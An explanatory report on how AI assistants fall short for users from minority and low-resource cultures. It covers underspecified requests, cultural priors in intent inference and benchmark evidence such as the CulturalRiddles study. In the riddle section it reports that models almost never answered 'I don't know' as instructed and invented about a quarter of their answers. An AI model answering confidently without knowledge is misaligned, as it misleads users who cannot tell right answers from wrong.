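# How well AI assistants serve users from minority and low-resource cultures

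## What does an assistant need to know to understand a request?

An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks described in ordinary language. Most assistants run on a large language model, a statistical system trained on text. The information such a model has about a people is roughly what they and others have written about them. Some communities have produced far less text than others, and researchers have begun to measure how much less information models have about those communities.

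Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, a task described in *Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021). After each guess, the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the actual next word would have been slightly more probable. Over an enormous number of guesses, the model picks up grammar and other regularities in the text, such as that "Paris" tends to follow "the capital of France is", or that wedding guests bring presents. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions, but most of its knowledge of the world comes from the earlier stage. It will therefore learn a great deal about a custom that a million web pages describe, but may learn nothing about one that people learn from relatives and rarely write about.

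The supply of text is very uneven across languages. According to Daniel Mahler in the World Bank's *How well does AI speak your language?* (2026), English alone accounts for nearly half of the world's web addresses, while languages spoken mainly in poorer countries have a small share, even with hundreds of millions of speakers.

### What a request leaves out

This unevenness matters more because people rarely spell out what they want. Wagner, Rosensweig and Abend (2026), in *Position*, treat a request as two sets of constraints on the answer: those the user states, and those the user expects the listener to fill in from context. An answer that breaks either kind of constraint fails. For example, a dinner recipe built around a meat that the user's religion forbids is a failure, even if the user asked only for a dinner recipe.

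Wagner and colleagues distinguish several reasons people leave things unsaid. A speaker may have a definite outcome in mind and rely on shared knowledge to convey it, or may have no conscious preference until a wrong answer reveals one. A manager who tells an engineer to "handle the deployment" is delegating, and trusts the engineer's judgement but won't accept just any result. Sometimes the speaker doesn't care, and any reasonable answer will do. The same short sentence can come from any of these states of mind, so a listener needs other information to work out which gaps matter.

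None of this is carelessness. Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011), in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language*, show that any efficient system of communication will look ambiguous once someone lifts its messages out of their setting. Their argument uses Shannon entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. Write H[M] for a listener's uncertainty about the intended meaning before hearing anything, and H[M|C] for the uncertainty that remains once the listener knows the context. If context tells the listener anything at all about meaning, then

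H[M] > H[M|C].

An efficient speaker says only what the listener can't already infer from context. For example, "run" has many dictionary meanings, but listeners at a baseball game know which one is meant.

The proof explicitly assumes that speaker and listener have the same, or very similar, probabilistic models of language and of the world. Two neighbours discussing a funeral in their own village easily meet this condition, but a villager and an AI model trained mostly on text from other cultures may not. In that case, the villager's request, though sensibly brief, leaves out information the model cannot infer.

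Users often leave out information that an assistant needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had a complete instruction in front of them and had to convey it through a chat window. They conveyed all of it only 34% of the time. Choi, Son and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Leave Unsaid*, took 653 real questions with pictures from Korean web forums and paired each with a rewrite that stated the missing context. For example, "How do I remove this?" became a question about the metal fitting that stays on a ceiling after a hook-shaped hanger comes off. Rewriting alone raised the scores of the six models tested by 8 to 22 points. GPT-5 went from 48.0% to 57.6%, and the much smaller GPT-5 Nano from 21.2% to 43.0%. Letting GPT-5 search the web with the original question helped less than rewriting did, which makes sense, since search results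 also depend on what the query specifies.

These figures are limited evidence about culture. The rewrites described part of what the pictures showed, so some of the gain must come from help with interpreting the pictures. Only 23.7% of the questions required distinctively Korean knowledge, such as the layout of a Seoul subway sign. The experiment does establish that ordinary questions leave out a good deal and that these omissions made answers less accurate.

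To understand some requests, an assistant needs to know the relevant norms, meaning what people in a community usually expect of one another in a given situation. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, observes that to grasp the intention behind an instruction, a machine may need to understand the culture, institutions and practices that let people work out what a term implies. Users whose practices barely appear in the training text have the most reason to worry that an assistant lacks this understanding.

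### Low-resource languages and low-resource cultures

A low-resource language has little digital text to train on. Researchers often grade languages by counting their pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. *CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of riddles that members of 62 communities wrote in their own languages. It classes a language as high-resource if the archive holds at least 10 million pages in it, medium-resource if at least 100,000, low-resource if at least 10,000, and extremely low-resource if fewer.

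A page count is a convenient measure of a language's resources, but it is only one of several in use. *In Data or Invisible* (2026) notes that most studies divide languages into high- and low-resource, using criteria that vary widely. Nigatu and colleagues read 150 papers for *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages* (2024) and found that the label rested on four kinds of criteria: social and political history, human and digital resources, existing data and tools, and how much say speakers have in what is built for them. The number of speakers is a poor guide, since Quechua has millions and is still low-resource. *Contextualising Levels of Language Resourcedness that affect NLP tasks* (2023) argues that a language can also stop being low-resource, and gives Arabic as an example.

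A low-resource culture is a community whose practices, references and norms are sparsely covered in training data, whatever language its members write in. *CALM* (2026), a paper on making language models culturally aware, similarly defines low-resource groups as cultural communities with very limited data coverage. Its examples include Laos, Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Serbia. The classification it uses also considers economic development, which is a rough guide at best, since rich countries can also contain poorly documented communities.

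An AI model can be fluent in a user's language without knowing the user's culture, as the Cherokee Nation in the United States illustrates. Nigatu and colleagues report that around 2,000 of its 300,000 people speak Cherokee. The others presumably write mostly in English, which has more web text than any other language, so a Cherokee user who types in English gets the model's most fluent responses. But fluency in English does not include knowledge of what Cherokee families expect of one another at a wedding or a burial, and a test of the model's English would not reveal whether it has that knowledge.

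The same problem is larger but less visible in widely spoken languages. People in Argentina, Cuba, Peru and Spain speak Spanish but have different politics, food and childhood songs. Nguyen and colleagues grade a dialect by the page count of the language it belongs to, so Sudanese Arabic counts as high-resource because Arabic does. Yet its speakers are among the eight communities whose riddles the models had the most trouble answering. *NileChat* (2025), a project to adapt models to Moroccan and Egyptian Arabic, makes the general point that developers sort their data by language, whereas communities form around social ties, perspectives and values.

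Nguyen and colleagues use the national-linguistic community as their unit, such as Spanish in Mexico or Hungarian in Hungary, because neither language nor country alone captures the context. They rightly call this unit imperfect, since about a quarter of the riddle writers they surveyed said their riddles relied mostly on regional or local knowledge, which a national label does not capture. Written sources about a culture may also be in another language. The customs of a people whose own language has hardly any web pages may be described at length in English or French, though usually by visitors.

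### Inferring the intent

Intent inference means working out what a user wants from the request and its context. The standard way to reason about it is Bayes' rule, a theorem about how evidence should change a probability:

P(intent | request) ∝ P(intent) × P(request | intent).

The left side is the probability that the user has a certain intent, given what the user wrote. It is proportional to the product of the prior and the likelihood. The prior, P(intent), is the probability of that intent before the listener considers the request. The likelihood, P(request | intent), is the probability that someone with that intent would write these words. The listener computes this product for every candidate intent, then scales the results so that they add up to one.

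*CEMIR vs. FISER* (2026), a comparison of two methods of recognising intent, traces the idea from Bayesian theory of mind, in cognitive science, to a system named CLIPS. Bayesian theory of mind treats a person's behaviour as the result of rational planning and infers their goals from their actions. CLIPS uses a language model to score how likely an ambiguous instruction would be under each plan the person might have. Other systems don't use Bayes' rule. Tomcat, for example, prompts a language model with a few worked examples, and it matches human participants at inferring what an incomplete instruction meant. An everyday assistant doesn't work through Bayes' rule step by step either, but the rule is useful for separating what the listener already believed from what the user's words added.

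When the intent of a request depends on customs, a model relies on a cultural prior, which is its assumptions about the user's practices and wishes before the request settles the matter. This prior can strongly affect the answer. In an invented example, a user asks an assistant, "What should I bring to a funeral?" In the user's community, 90% of guests bring cash for the bereaved family and 10% bring food. The model learned mostly from text about other communities, and its prior is 20% cash and 80% food.

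The question contains no cue about the community, so it is equally likely under both readings and the model's prior does not change. The model answers "food". This is its default, the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt indicates a culture. The default is wrong for nine in ten guests from this community, and the only error in the model's reasoning is the prior it started with.

Suppose the user then adds that the family will be writing down what each guest gave, and that this remark is ten times as likely to come from someone expected to bring cash as from someone expected to bring food. The model began with odds of 20 to 80 for cash, or 0.25. Multiplying by ten gives odds of 2.5, a probability of 2.5/3.5, or about 71%. The model's answer changes to "cash", although it still gives food a 29% probability. A listener who started from the community's true proportions would be about 99%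 sure of cash.

The table repeats the sum for cues of different strengths, all of them as invented as the funeral.

| How many times likelier the cue is under "cash" | Model's probability of cash | Probability from the true proportions |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 20% | 90% |
| 3 times | 43% | 96% |
| 10 times | 71% | 99% |
| 100 times | 96% | 99.9% |

The two listeners differ by 70 points with no cue and by about four with a very strong one. Priors therefore matter most when requests are short and cues are few. To overturn a prior of four to one for "food", a cue must be more than four times as likely under "cash". If it is only three times as likely, the model's best guess is still "food". Three paragraphs about the family, the town and the order of service will probably include several sufficiently strong cues by accident, but an eight-word request typed on a phone will include none.

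The cue helps only if the model recognises it, which it is less likely to do for a thinly documented community. A model with no training data on the practice of recording gifts may treat the remark as about equally likely under either reading, so the probability stays at 20%. Thin data can therefore distort the likelihood as well as the prior. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) describes a listener's understanding of a message in this same Bayesian form, and allows two parties to hold different priors and different likelihoods even when the message arrives intact. A listener can also be very confident of the wrong meaning, so confidence doesn't show that the two parties have understood each other.

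The other complication is that some mistakes are worse than others. On Abbaschian's account, a rational listener chooses the interpretation with the smallest expected loss, which need not be the most probable one. If arriving without cash would offend the family more than four times as badly as arriving with an unwanted envelope, the assistant should advise cash even at its original 20% probability that cash is expected. But how badly each mistake offends also depends on the community, and the model may have no better information about that than about the custom. Real assistants can list several options or ask the user instead of choosing one interpretation, but the prior still influences which options they list and whether asking seems worthwhile.

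An assistant that advises a mourner to bring a casserole has failed the user, even though it may have been trying to help. AI researchers call a system intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its user wants. Kenton and colleagues distinguish intent alignment from competence, so an intent-aligned assistant can still make mistakes.

An AI system has value alignment if its aims match human values, not just the wishes expressed in a request. Gabriel describes such a system as one that does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. There is dispute over how much of this wider understanding is already required for intent alignment.

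## How much do models know about small communities?

Researchers test how much models know about customs such as funeral gifts by asking questions about life in many places and comparing the models' answers with what local people say. They call a fixed set of such questions a benchmark.

The best-known figures come from *BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024), which put the same 500 questions about food, sport, family, education, holidays and work to people in 16 countries and regions, and then to 16 language models. A typical question asks what snack preschool children usually eat. Five local people answered each question, and a model's answer counted as correct if it matched any of theirs. On average, the models answered 79.22% of questions about the United States correctly, compared with 50.78% for Iran, 21.18% for northern Nigeria and 12.18% for Ethiopia.

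The second International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), repeats the first and last of these figures, as 79% and 12%. They are now mainly of historical interest because they come from old models. The American questions were in English and the Ethiopian ones in Amharic, so a model could fail the Ethiopian questions because it knew little about Ethiopia or because its Amharic was poor. GPT-4, the strongest of the 16 models, had a somewhat smaller gap of 57 points between its best and worst countries.

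Language can't explain all of these results, since GPT-4 scored 31.63 points lower on North Korea than on South Korea when the questions were in Korean. Myung and colleagues had trouble finding enough North Koreans who had spent most of their lives there, so that figure is less reliable than the others. Another test, *BertaQA* (2024), included questions of worldwide interest and questions about Basque culture. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, both leading models then, answered over 90% of the worldwide questions correctly and about 72% of the Basque ones.

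Large gaps persisted in a newer model. *SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended the everyday questions to 33 pairings of a language with a place. On the new pairings, GPT-4.1, a successor to GPT-4, got 85.2% of short answers right for Singapore in English and 78.6% for France in French, but 41.0% for Ireland in Irish and 31.2% for Morocco in Arabic. Arabic alone does not explain the low score for Morocco, because the same model got 64.6% for Egypt. In Tamil, it got 65.2% for Singapore and 38.6% for Sri Lanka.

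Some of these scores are probably too low. Ousidhoum and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched a local person's wording, after allowing for differences such as word endings and accents. They didn't accept answers that were merely close in meaning because a croissant and cake are similar, but only one of them may be the usual local breakfast. This method can mark correct answers wrong in dialects whose spelling varies, which may have lowered the Moroccan score, though GPT-4.1 got only 43.4% on Morocco even in English.

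### Riddles from 62 communities

The most detailed evidence comes from *CulturalRiddles*, a collection that Nguyen and colleagues published in October 2026. Over six months, 167 volunteers wrote its 6,191 riddles for 62 communities in 45 countries. Each community aimed for 100 riddles. All of them covered eight shared topics, including politics, history, sports and everyday life, and each chose two more. Japan's riddles include a set on public bath etiquette, and the Sindhi riddles from India include one on small wedding traditions.

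A riddle in this collection is an indirect question with one short answer. A German example asks for the name of the German 9/11. The solver has to notice that Germans write the day before the month, so the date is 9 November, and then recall that this date is called *Schicksalstag*, the day of fate. Some models answered with the attacks of September 2001. A model can therefore have the relevant fact and still fail because it doesn't connect the clue to it.

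Nguyen and colleagues tested 28 configurations, each a model with particular settings, such as extra time to reason or access to web search. They used the same English instructions for all of them, naming the community and the topic and telling the model to answer "I don't know" if that was the case. The models therefore did not have to infer which culture a riddle came from, whereas people who type short requests into an assistant often leave that information out.

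Native speakers did most of the scoring. A program first accepted answers identical to the writer's own and rejected blank ones. Speakers of each language then judged 68,067 distinct answers. Models often gave the same answer, so these judgements covered 59% of the 170,520 responses. Two further language models judged most of the rest, and their judgements counted only when they agreed. Four communities had no valid scores from native speakers and one set of riddles arrived too late, so the accuracy figures cover 57 communities.

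Comparing answers with the writer's alone would have missed about 47% of the correct ones. Where two native speakers independently scored the same answers, their agreement on which were correct was 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The two judging models were a little lenient with the strongest systems, so the top scores may be slightly too high. Both accepted 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that native speakers had rejected.

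### Results by community

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro came first, with 79.4% of its answers correct. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 76.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 with extended reasoning got 66.0%. Most of the other configurations scored below 40%.

Models do much worse on riddles from some small communities than their average scores suggest. No configuration got more than 22% of the riddles right in either Lumasaba (Uganda) or Mongondow (Indonesia). The eight hardest communities also include speakers of Yoruba in Nigeria, Afaan Oromo in Ethiopia and Buginese in Indonesia. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 43% across these eight and GPT-5.5 averaged 39%, about half their overall scores. By contrast, even the median configuration got 73% of the riddles from the United States right.

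Accuracy is lower for languages with less web text. The table groups languages by the four resource levels described earlier and pools all configurations.

| Resources of the language | Correct answers | Odds of a correct answer, relative to high-resource |
|---|---|---|
| High | 37.0% | 1 |
| Medium | 30.8% | 0.49 |
| Low | 18.0% | 0.10 |
| Extremely low | 12.7% | 0.04 |

The last column adjusts for which model answered and for features of the riddle such as its length. After this adjustment, the odds of a correct answer are about 25 times as high for a riddle in a high-resource language as for one in an extremely low-resource language. The gap looks smaller in the percentages partly because they pool strong models with very weak ones, which fail at almost everything. The odds ratios are rough estimates. The one for extremely low-resource languages could plausibly be anywhere from 0.01 to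 0.15, and the one for medium-resource languages is compatible with no difference from high-resource languages.

Page counts are still a poor guide to how well models do on any particular community. Within each level, community scores have a standard deviation of 8 to 13 points. Swahili, a medium-resource language, and Sudanese Arabic are both among the eight hardest. Scores differ by 5 to 26 points between communities that share both a language and a script.

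Average accuracy was 46.3% on riddles in Chinese from Singapore but only 28.5% on those from mainland China, which use the same simplified script. The web is unlikely to hold more about Singapore than about China. A likelier explanation is that the two groups of writers produced riddles of different difficulty, and the same may be true of other pairs.

Nguyen and colleagues also examined why some riddles were harder than others, leaving aside differences between the models. About 60% of the variation in difficulty was between individual riddles, 24% between languages, 13% between communities with the same language, and 2% between topics. So riddles about everyday life were not much easier for the models than riddles about politics or history. Riddles were harder when the answer was a rare word. One riddle in Konkani, from the west coast of India, describes a layered Christmas sweet. The answer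 is *bebinca*, a Goan pudding. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both answered *kuswar*, the platter of Christmas sweets that includes *bebinca*, a mistake that would be obvious to a Goan but probably not to a visitor.

### Translation, guessing and search

To estimate how much of the models' difficulty came from language, Nguyen and colleagues gave five models English translations of riddles from five of the communities where accuracy was lowest. They first removed 41 translations that contained the answer, such as a riddle about pottery that mentioned pottery. Translation raised accuracy on the rest from 22.1% to 32.4%. The same models score about 69% on riddles from high-resource communities, so translation closed about a fifth of the 47-point gap. Accuracy rose by 14 to 18 points for Buginese, Lumasaba and Yoruba, but there was no detectable gain for Sudanese Arabic.

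The one-fifth figure is approximate. A translation can lose a pun or an allusion that the solver needs, which would make language look less important than it is. The riddles from high-resource communities were also different, and no native speaker checked the answers to the English versions. Even so, most of the gap remained when the models could read the riddles in English, the language they handle best.

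Models rarely responded "I don't know", although their instructions called for it. Such responses made up 0.80% of the 132,940 that native speakers or fixed rules scored, while another 24.19% were invented or unrelated to the riddle. No configuration gave them more than 3.81% of the time, including those that got nine in ten riddles wrong. This matters to users as much as the missing knowledge does, because someone who needs to ask about an unfamiliar custom can't tell a wrong answer from a right one.

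Models adapted to a region did not do especially well on riddles from that region. Tiny Aya, a family of small models, has versions for different parts of the world, but they performed about equally on each region's riddles. Qwen-SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asia, beat the general model Qwen3.5 of the same size by 5.5 points, but its lead was not detectably larger on Southeast Asian riddles than on others. With around a hundred riddles per community, a small regional benefit could have gone undetected.

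GPT-5.5 scored 11.8 points lower with web search, and no other configuration had search. When search turned a right answer wrong, the model most often named a different thing of the same kind as the correct answer. Familiar associations can mislead models, as in a Kenyan riddle about the home of the Lunatic Express, a nickname for the Uganda Railway. The answer is the Railway Museum in Nairobi, but several models gave the railway itself. They had recognised the nickname and ignored the word "home". Searching for the nickname would presumably encourage the same mistake. The riddle writers had tried to make riddles that a single search could not solve, so the result is weak evidence of how search affects questions about plain facts.

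### How hard the riddles are

These riddles are harder than most things people ask an assistant. Nguyen and colleagues wanted tricky questions, and 46.1% of the writers who answered a survey had tested riddles on AI tools to judge the difficulty. A second native speaker checked that each riddle was solvable, but not everyone in the community had to be able to solve it. Some depend on belonging to a certain generation or knowing a certain region. People also miss riddles. On an earlier set of traditional Bangla riddles that Nguyen and colleagues cite, humans scored 83% and the best model about 56%.

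Ordinary questions about Lumasaba speakers may be much easier than riddles, or may supply context that riddle writers deliberately leave out, so a score of 22% on Lumasaba riddles doesn't mean that an assistant gets four in five ordinary questions wrong. The differences between communities are more informative than the scores themselves because all the writers worked from the same instructions, although the Chinese riddles show that shared instructions don't guarantee equal difficulty. The scorers saw only the final answers, so they couldn't tell whether a model lacked the knowledge or misread the riddle, and each problem would need a different fix.

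Nguyen and colleagues later turned the riddles into crosswords, with newer models among the 11 configurations they ran. The puzzles comprised 53 grids with 5,057 entries. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra placed 88.3% of the answers correctly, which looks like a clear advance on 79.4%. But the two figures measure different things:

- In a crossword the solver knows how long each answer is and can use letters from the answers that cross it. The original riddles offered neither.
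- The crossword counted only the writer's own answer, whereas native speakers had accepted valid alternatives to the original riddles.
- The set of communities changed. The researchers could not build reliable grids for Thai, Kannada, Buginese or the varieties of Chinese.
- Filling in a grid is a skill of its own. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 75.6% when it listed its answers and 5.4% when it had to lay them out in the grid.

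The first difference makes the crossword easier and the second makes it stricter, so it isn't obvious which test is harder overall. Giving crossing letters as well as lengths raised the share of matching answers by only 1.6 points, which could be chance. The score of 88.3% under strict matching suggests that models can now do better than 79.4%. But it doesn't show whether they now do as well on the smallest communities as on larger ones, because each of the 53 puzzles counts equally in the average and a model could fail one completely and lose less than two points.

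### Common sense and practical problems

Other recent tests cover knowledge that ordinary members of a community would have. For *Global PIQA* (2025), over 350 researchers from more than 65 countries wrote questions about everyday matters in 136 language varieties. They were meant to choose things that an average native speaker would probably know, and each question has one right and one wrong solution. About 60% of the questions involve local foods, customs, sayings or other culturally specific things. Proprietary models do well overall, and some average over 90% across languages.

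That result is much more encouraging than the riddle results, partly because of the format. With two options, a model that knows 80% of the answers and guesses the rest will score about 90%. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing one. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026) asked models the same 59 questions in both forms, and GPT-4o mini picked the right option 87.0% of the time but wrote a fully correct explanation only 2.3% of the time. Most requests to an assistant resemble the second task, since a user who asks what to bring to a funeral does not supply the options.

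*Global PIQA* also reports that even the best proprietary model scores 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. This gap comes from a second set of questions, on topics such as the properties of objects and simple counting, which the researchers translated into 131 language varieties. They kept these questions as free of cultural content as they could, so a low score indicates trouble with the language rather than a lack of cultural knowledge. Scores on the culturally specific questions can't be compared across languages in the same way, because each group of authors wrote its own questions and some will have written harder ones.

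*CulturALL* (Lin, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests models on practical problems. Each problem describes someone's situation without naming the relevant custom or rule, and the model has to work out what applies. In one, the model must recognise a late-August festival in China, recall its customs and advise on flowers according to their symbolic meaning. The collection has 2,610 problems from 51 countries and regions, in 14 languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search did best of the 15 configurations tested, solving 44.48% of the problems.

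The design makes that number low. Lin and colleagues treated a draft as easy if at least two of three older models could solve it, and asked annotators to make easy drafts harder where they could. They then dropped every problem that all 15 configurations solved. Because the remaining problems were selected for being difficult for models, they are useful for comparing models but not for estimating how often assistants fail in practice. The selection also makes comparisons between languages less reliable. Serbian was relatively easy and Japanese relatively hard, the opposite of what the amount of text in each would predict.

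In this test, web search raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 6.59 points, but the Qwen models gained little or nothing. Differences between the questions may explain why this result conflicts with the one for the riddles. Many practical problems depend on visa rules or regulations that can be found on a web page, while solving the riddles requires associations that people in a community share but may never have stated explicitly. This is only a guess, because the tests also used different models.

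Lin and colleagues count norms as one kind of cultural knowledge, along with local vocabulary, regulations and general common sense, so a single overall score cannot show how well models know norms alone. For the funeral question, a score for norms would be more useful than a count of the regional dishes a model can name.

### Countries and their spokespeople

Most of these tests define a culture by country, language or both. Lin and colleagues define a cultural group as the population of a country or region, and acknowledge that this does not capture how religion, age, class, gender and education also shape people's outlook. *CULTUREMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 375 papers on culture and language technology, 320 of which contributed datasets, and found that the datasets rely more on coarse stand-ins for culture such as these than on frameworks from social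 science.

The everyday questions from 2024 suggest that a country is a coarse unit for describing culture. When Myung and colleagues asked five people from the same place the same question, the most popular answer received 3.16 votes on average, so nearly two in five people said something else. The scoring allowed for this by accepting any of the five people's answers. However, a model can still get full marks by knowing only what the majority does, even if it knows nothing about a minority whose members were not among the five.

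The lack of separate scores for communities within a country is a serious omission for low-resource cultures inside well-documented countries. A high score on the United States is no evidence that a model knows Cherokee customs. National scores therefore probably understate the problem for such groups, and these tests don't show by how much. *CulturalRiddles* divides countries more finely than most, with ten communities in India alone, but it does so by language, so a community that shares the majority's language still gets no separate score.

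The other difficulty is that few people represent each community. *CulturalRiddles* typically had one or two writers per community. For Lumasaba and Mongondow, one person wrote the riddles and one person scored the answers. Few of the hardest communities had a second scorer. Nguyen and colleagues recruited volunteers through social media and personal networks and required basic English, so the writers are likely to be younger, better educated and more often online than others in their communities.

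Lin and colleagues relied on 15 volunteers for 14 languages. The Korean, Spanish, English and Japanese material came from Chinese nationals who had studied those languages, and the volunteer for Japanese had lived in Japan for one year. Language models rewrote some of the test questions from posts about other countries on Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social network. These questions may describe what a Chinese visitor noticed about a place, while residents might have asked about something else.

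If a model solves 22 of 100 riddles, sampling error would put its true rate on similar riddles by the same writer between about 14% and 30%. That is far below 79%, so an unlucky choice of riddles cannot explain the gap. But sampling error does not cover differences between writers, and a second writer with other interests or easier riddles might produce quite different scores. The best support for the finding about the smallest communities comes from other researchers, who used plain questions and five local people per place. They also got their lowest scores in Africa, from Ethiopia and northern Nigeria in 2024 and from Morocco among the places added in 2026.

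## How much of the gap is due to language?

A model can score badly on questions about Ethiopia because it handles Amharic poorly or because it lacks knowledge of the country. These problems need different fixes and affect different people. Weak Amharic harms anyone who writes in the language, even to ask about algebra, while gaps in knowledge of Ethiopian customs also harm Ethiopians who write in perfect English. To separate the two, researchers try to hold one constant while varying the other.

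### The cost of leaving English

The simplest experiment is to put the same request to a model in several languages. For *Language Models Entangle Language and Culture*, Jain and Chopra (2026) wrote 20 requests for advice on subjects such as health, business and education, modelled on real chatbot questions and with no hint of the user's culture. Five small and mid-sized models answered each request ten times in English, Chinese, Brazilian Portuguese, Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew, and another model graded the answers out of 5. Answers in Hindi, Swahili and Hebrew generally scored lower than those in the other three languages, although Sarvam-m, a model adapted for India, did relatively well in Hindi. English answers translated into Hindi still scored higher than Hindi answers translated into English, so the grader was not simply marking down Hindi text.

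The language of the request also changed the content of the answers. Jain and Chopra translated all the answers into English and used the grading model to identify which culture each one reflected. It was usually the culture associated with the original language. A model therefore treats the language of a request as a cue to the user's culture, which is often sensible. But this means that switching languages doesn't isolate the effect of language, since the model may also draw on different facts and habits.

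*Left Behind* (Beibitkhan, 2026) tested eight models on 50 questions in English, Kazakh and Mongolian, 20 of them about Kazakh or Mongolian culture. The models earned 90.7% of the available points in English, 76.9% in Kazakh and 74.0% in Mongolian, which gives gaps of 13.8 and 16.7 points. Much of this is due to one model, Aya Expanse, which was trained for broad language coverage. It fell from 82.3% in English to 15.7% in Kazakh and 4.7% in Mongolian, often because it wrote Kyrgyz instead of Kazakh. Without it, the average gaps shrink to about 6 and 8 points. The five models trained mainly on English, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, lost only 4 to 5 points.

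Beibitkhan also warns, rightly, that fluent prose can hide errors. In Kazakh, the models got 89.0% of the points for fluency but only 65.5% for accuracy. In English, they got 100% for fluency and 78.5% for accuracy. Accuracy was therefore 13 points lower in Kazakh and fluency 11 points lower. Because these drops are similar, the figures don't show that well-written wrong answers are much more common in Kazakh relative to badly written ones.

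Some questions in both experiments require knowledge as well as language, a requirement that comprehension tests mostly remove. In *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages*, Moskvina, Montero and colleagues (2026) gave three models 40 short puzzles that a reader can solve from the words alone. One describes who deceived whom in two clauses, the second in the passive, then asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. Linguists adapted the puzzles from English into 11 other languages, and 40 native speakers of each language answered them too. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for eight of the 12 languages.

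| Language | Humans | GPT-4o | Grok-3 | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 95 | 94 | 92 | 91 |
| Italian | 94 | 89 | 91 | 93 |
| Catalan | 94 | 92 | 87 | 77 |
| English | 94 | 82 | 91 | 75 |
| Turkish | 96 | 78 | 85 | 88 |
| Arabic | 95 | 77 | 79 | 74 |
| Greek | 94 | 72 | 66 | 63 |
| Japanese | 98 | 59 | 59 | 51 |

These results do not match the amount of text available in each language. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did much better in Spanish and Italian than in English, which has the most text. GPT-4o also did better in Catalan, a far smaller language. In Japanese, which has plenty of text, the models did little better than chance on the yes-or-no puzzles. The Japanese puzzles cannot have been confusing, because native speakers got 98% of them right.

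Moskvina and colleagues found that accuracy was higher in languages that resemble Spanish, and that having few speakers was a greater disadvantage for languages with non-Latin scripts. They suggest that tokenisation, the way a model cuts text into pieces before processing it, may suit some languages better than others, which is plausible, but they did not test it. The puzzles use one narrow type of sentence, so the results may reflect how older models handled the passive more than how well they understood a typical request.

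None of the 12 languages is among the really small ones. Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, covered 101 languages with a simpler test. They took pairs of sentences that differ in one word ending, where one version contains an agreement error of the "the dogs barks" kind, and checked which version the model considered more probable. Guessing would give 50%. They tested six families of openly available models, and the largest model in each, before its training to follow instructions, averaged as follows:

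- 98% in the seven languages with the most web text
- 94% in the next 38
- 83% in the next 20
- 65% in the 36 with the least.

The last group includes Gothic, which no community speaks today, so the group's average does not quite measure service to living people. Still, these results help explain the Spanish and Catalan scores. Once a language has a good deal of text, more text brings only small gains in grammar, and other features of the language can easily outweigh them. Below that level, the amount of text matters a great deal.

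A model also needs to get information from text in the user's language. *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (da Silva and Eicher, 2026) had five models read the same news-style articles in 18 languages and answer the same questions, always in English. On the harder questions, the models scored 0.456 out of 1 when the article was in English and about 0.078 (17%) lower when it was in one of the 16 target languages.

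Most of that loss also appeared in Portuguese, a well-documented language included for comparison, which scored 0.061 lower than English. The less well-documented languages scored only another 0.016 lower on average. Part of the drop from English to Portuguese may come from the scoring, which counted words shared with an English reference answer. A model that has read the English article can reuse its wording, but one that has read the Portuguese article has to translate and may choose a synonym. Languages with fewer resources tended to have larger gaps, but not consistently, and Swahili's gap was smaller than Portuguese's.

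### Knowledge that is missing in any language

Language appears to explain only part of the gap. Translating the hardest riddles in *CulturalRiddles* into English, a language models handle well, closed only about a fifth of the gap, and a study of two regional languages supports the same conclusion.

In *Information Asymmetry Across Language Varieties*, Pei, Peng and colleagues (2026) compared the Cantonese Wikipedia with the Mandarin one, and the Bavarian Wikipedia with the German one. They wrote 472 questions about facts that appear in the opening section of the smaller edition's article but not in that of its counterpart. They asked the questions in Mandarin and German, so the models did not have to understand Cantonese or Bavarian. Six openly available models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and gpt-oss families got between 8% and 24% right.

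One question asks where the *Hiatamadl*, an Alpine folk dance, gets its name. The name comes from a song whose singer doesn't care for shepherd girls. Qwen2.5-72B answered that it came from the dialect around Vienna and meant "here we dance".

When Pei and colleagues added the opening of the Cantonese or Bavarian article to the prompt, accuracy rose to between 60% and 89%. Translating the Cantonese text into Mandarin first changed accuracy by no more than about three points in either direction. The models could therefore read Cantonese well enough to use the information, and had failed earlier because they could not recall it.

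These questions are only partly about local culture. Just 36% of the Cantonese articles and 37% of the Bavarian ones were about the region where people speak the language. Others covered topics such as Japanese footballers or the Doppler effect, and the models did no worse on the regional articles than on the rest. The experiment shows that models miss facts recorded in a small edition of Wikipedia, whatever those facts are about. Models may do even worse on customs that nobody has recorded, but this experiment cannot test that.

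*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* deals directly with customs among the Igbo of Nigeria, including kinship, burial and etiquette. Besides the gap between picking the right option and explaining it, discussed earlier, the study compared eight models' answers to 59 open questions in English and Igbo. A native-speaking linguist rated each answer from 0 to 2 on cultural accuracy, richness, quality of language, and pragmatics (how well the answer suited the situation).

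The linguist judged 4% of the English answers correct. Asking the question in Igbo did not detectably change cultural accuracy for six of the eight models, but language quality fell for five models and pragmatics for three. The smallest models' scores fell sharply. Llama 3 8B Lite dropped from 3.03 points out of 8 to zero, and some answers repeated one phrase over and over.

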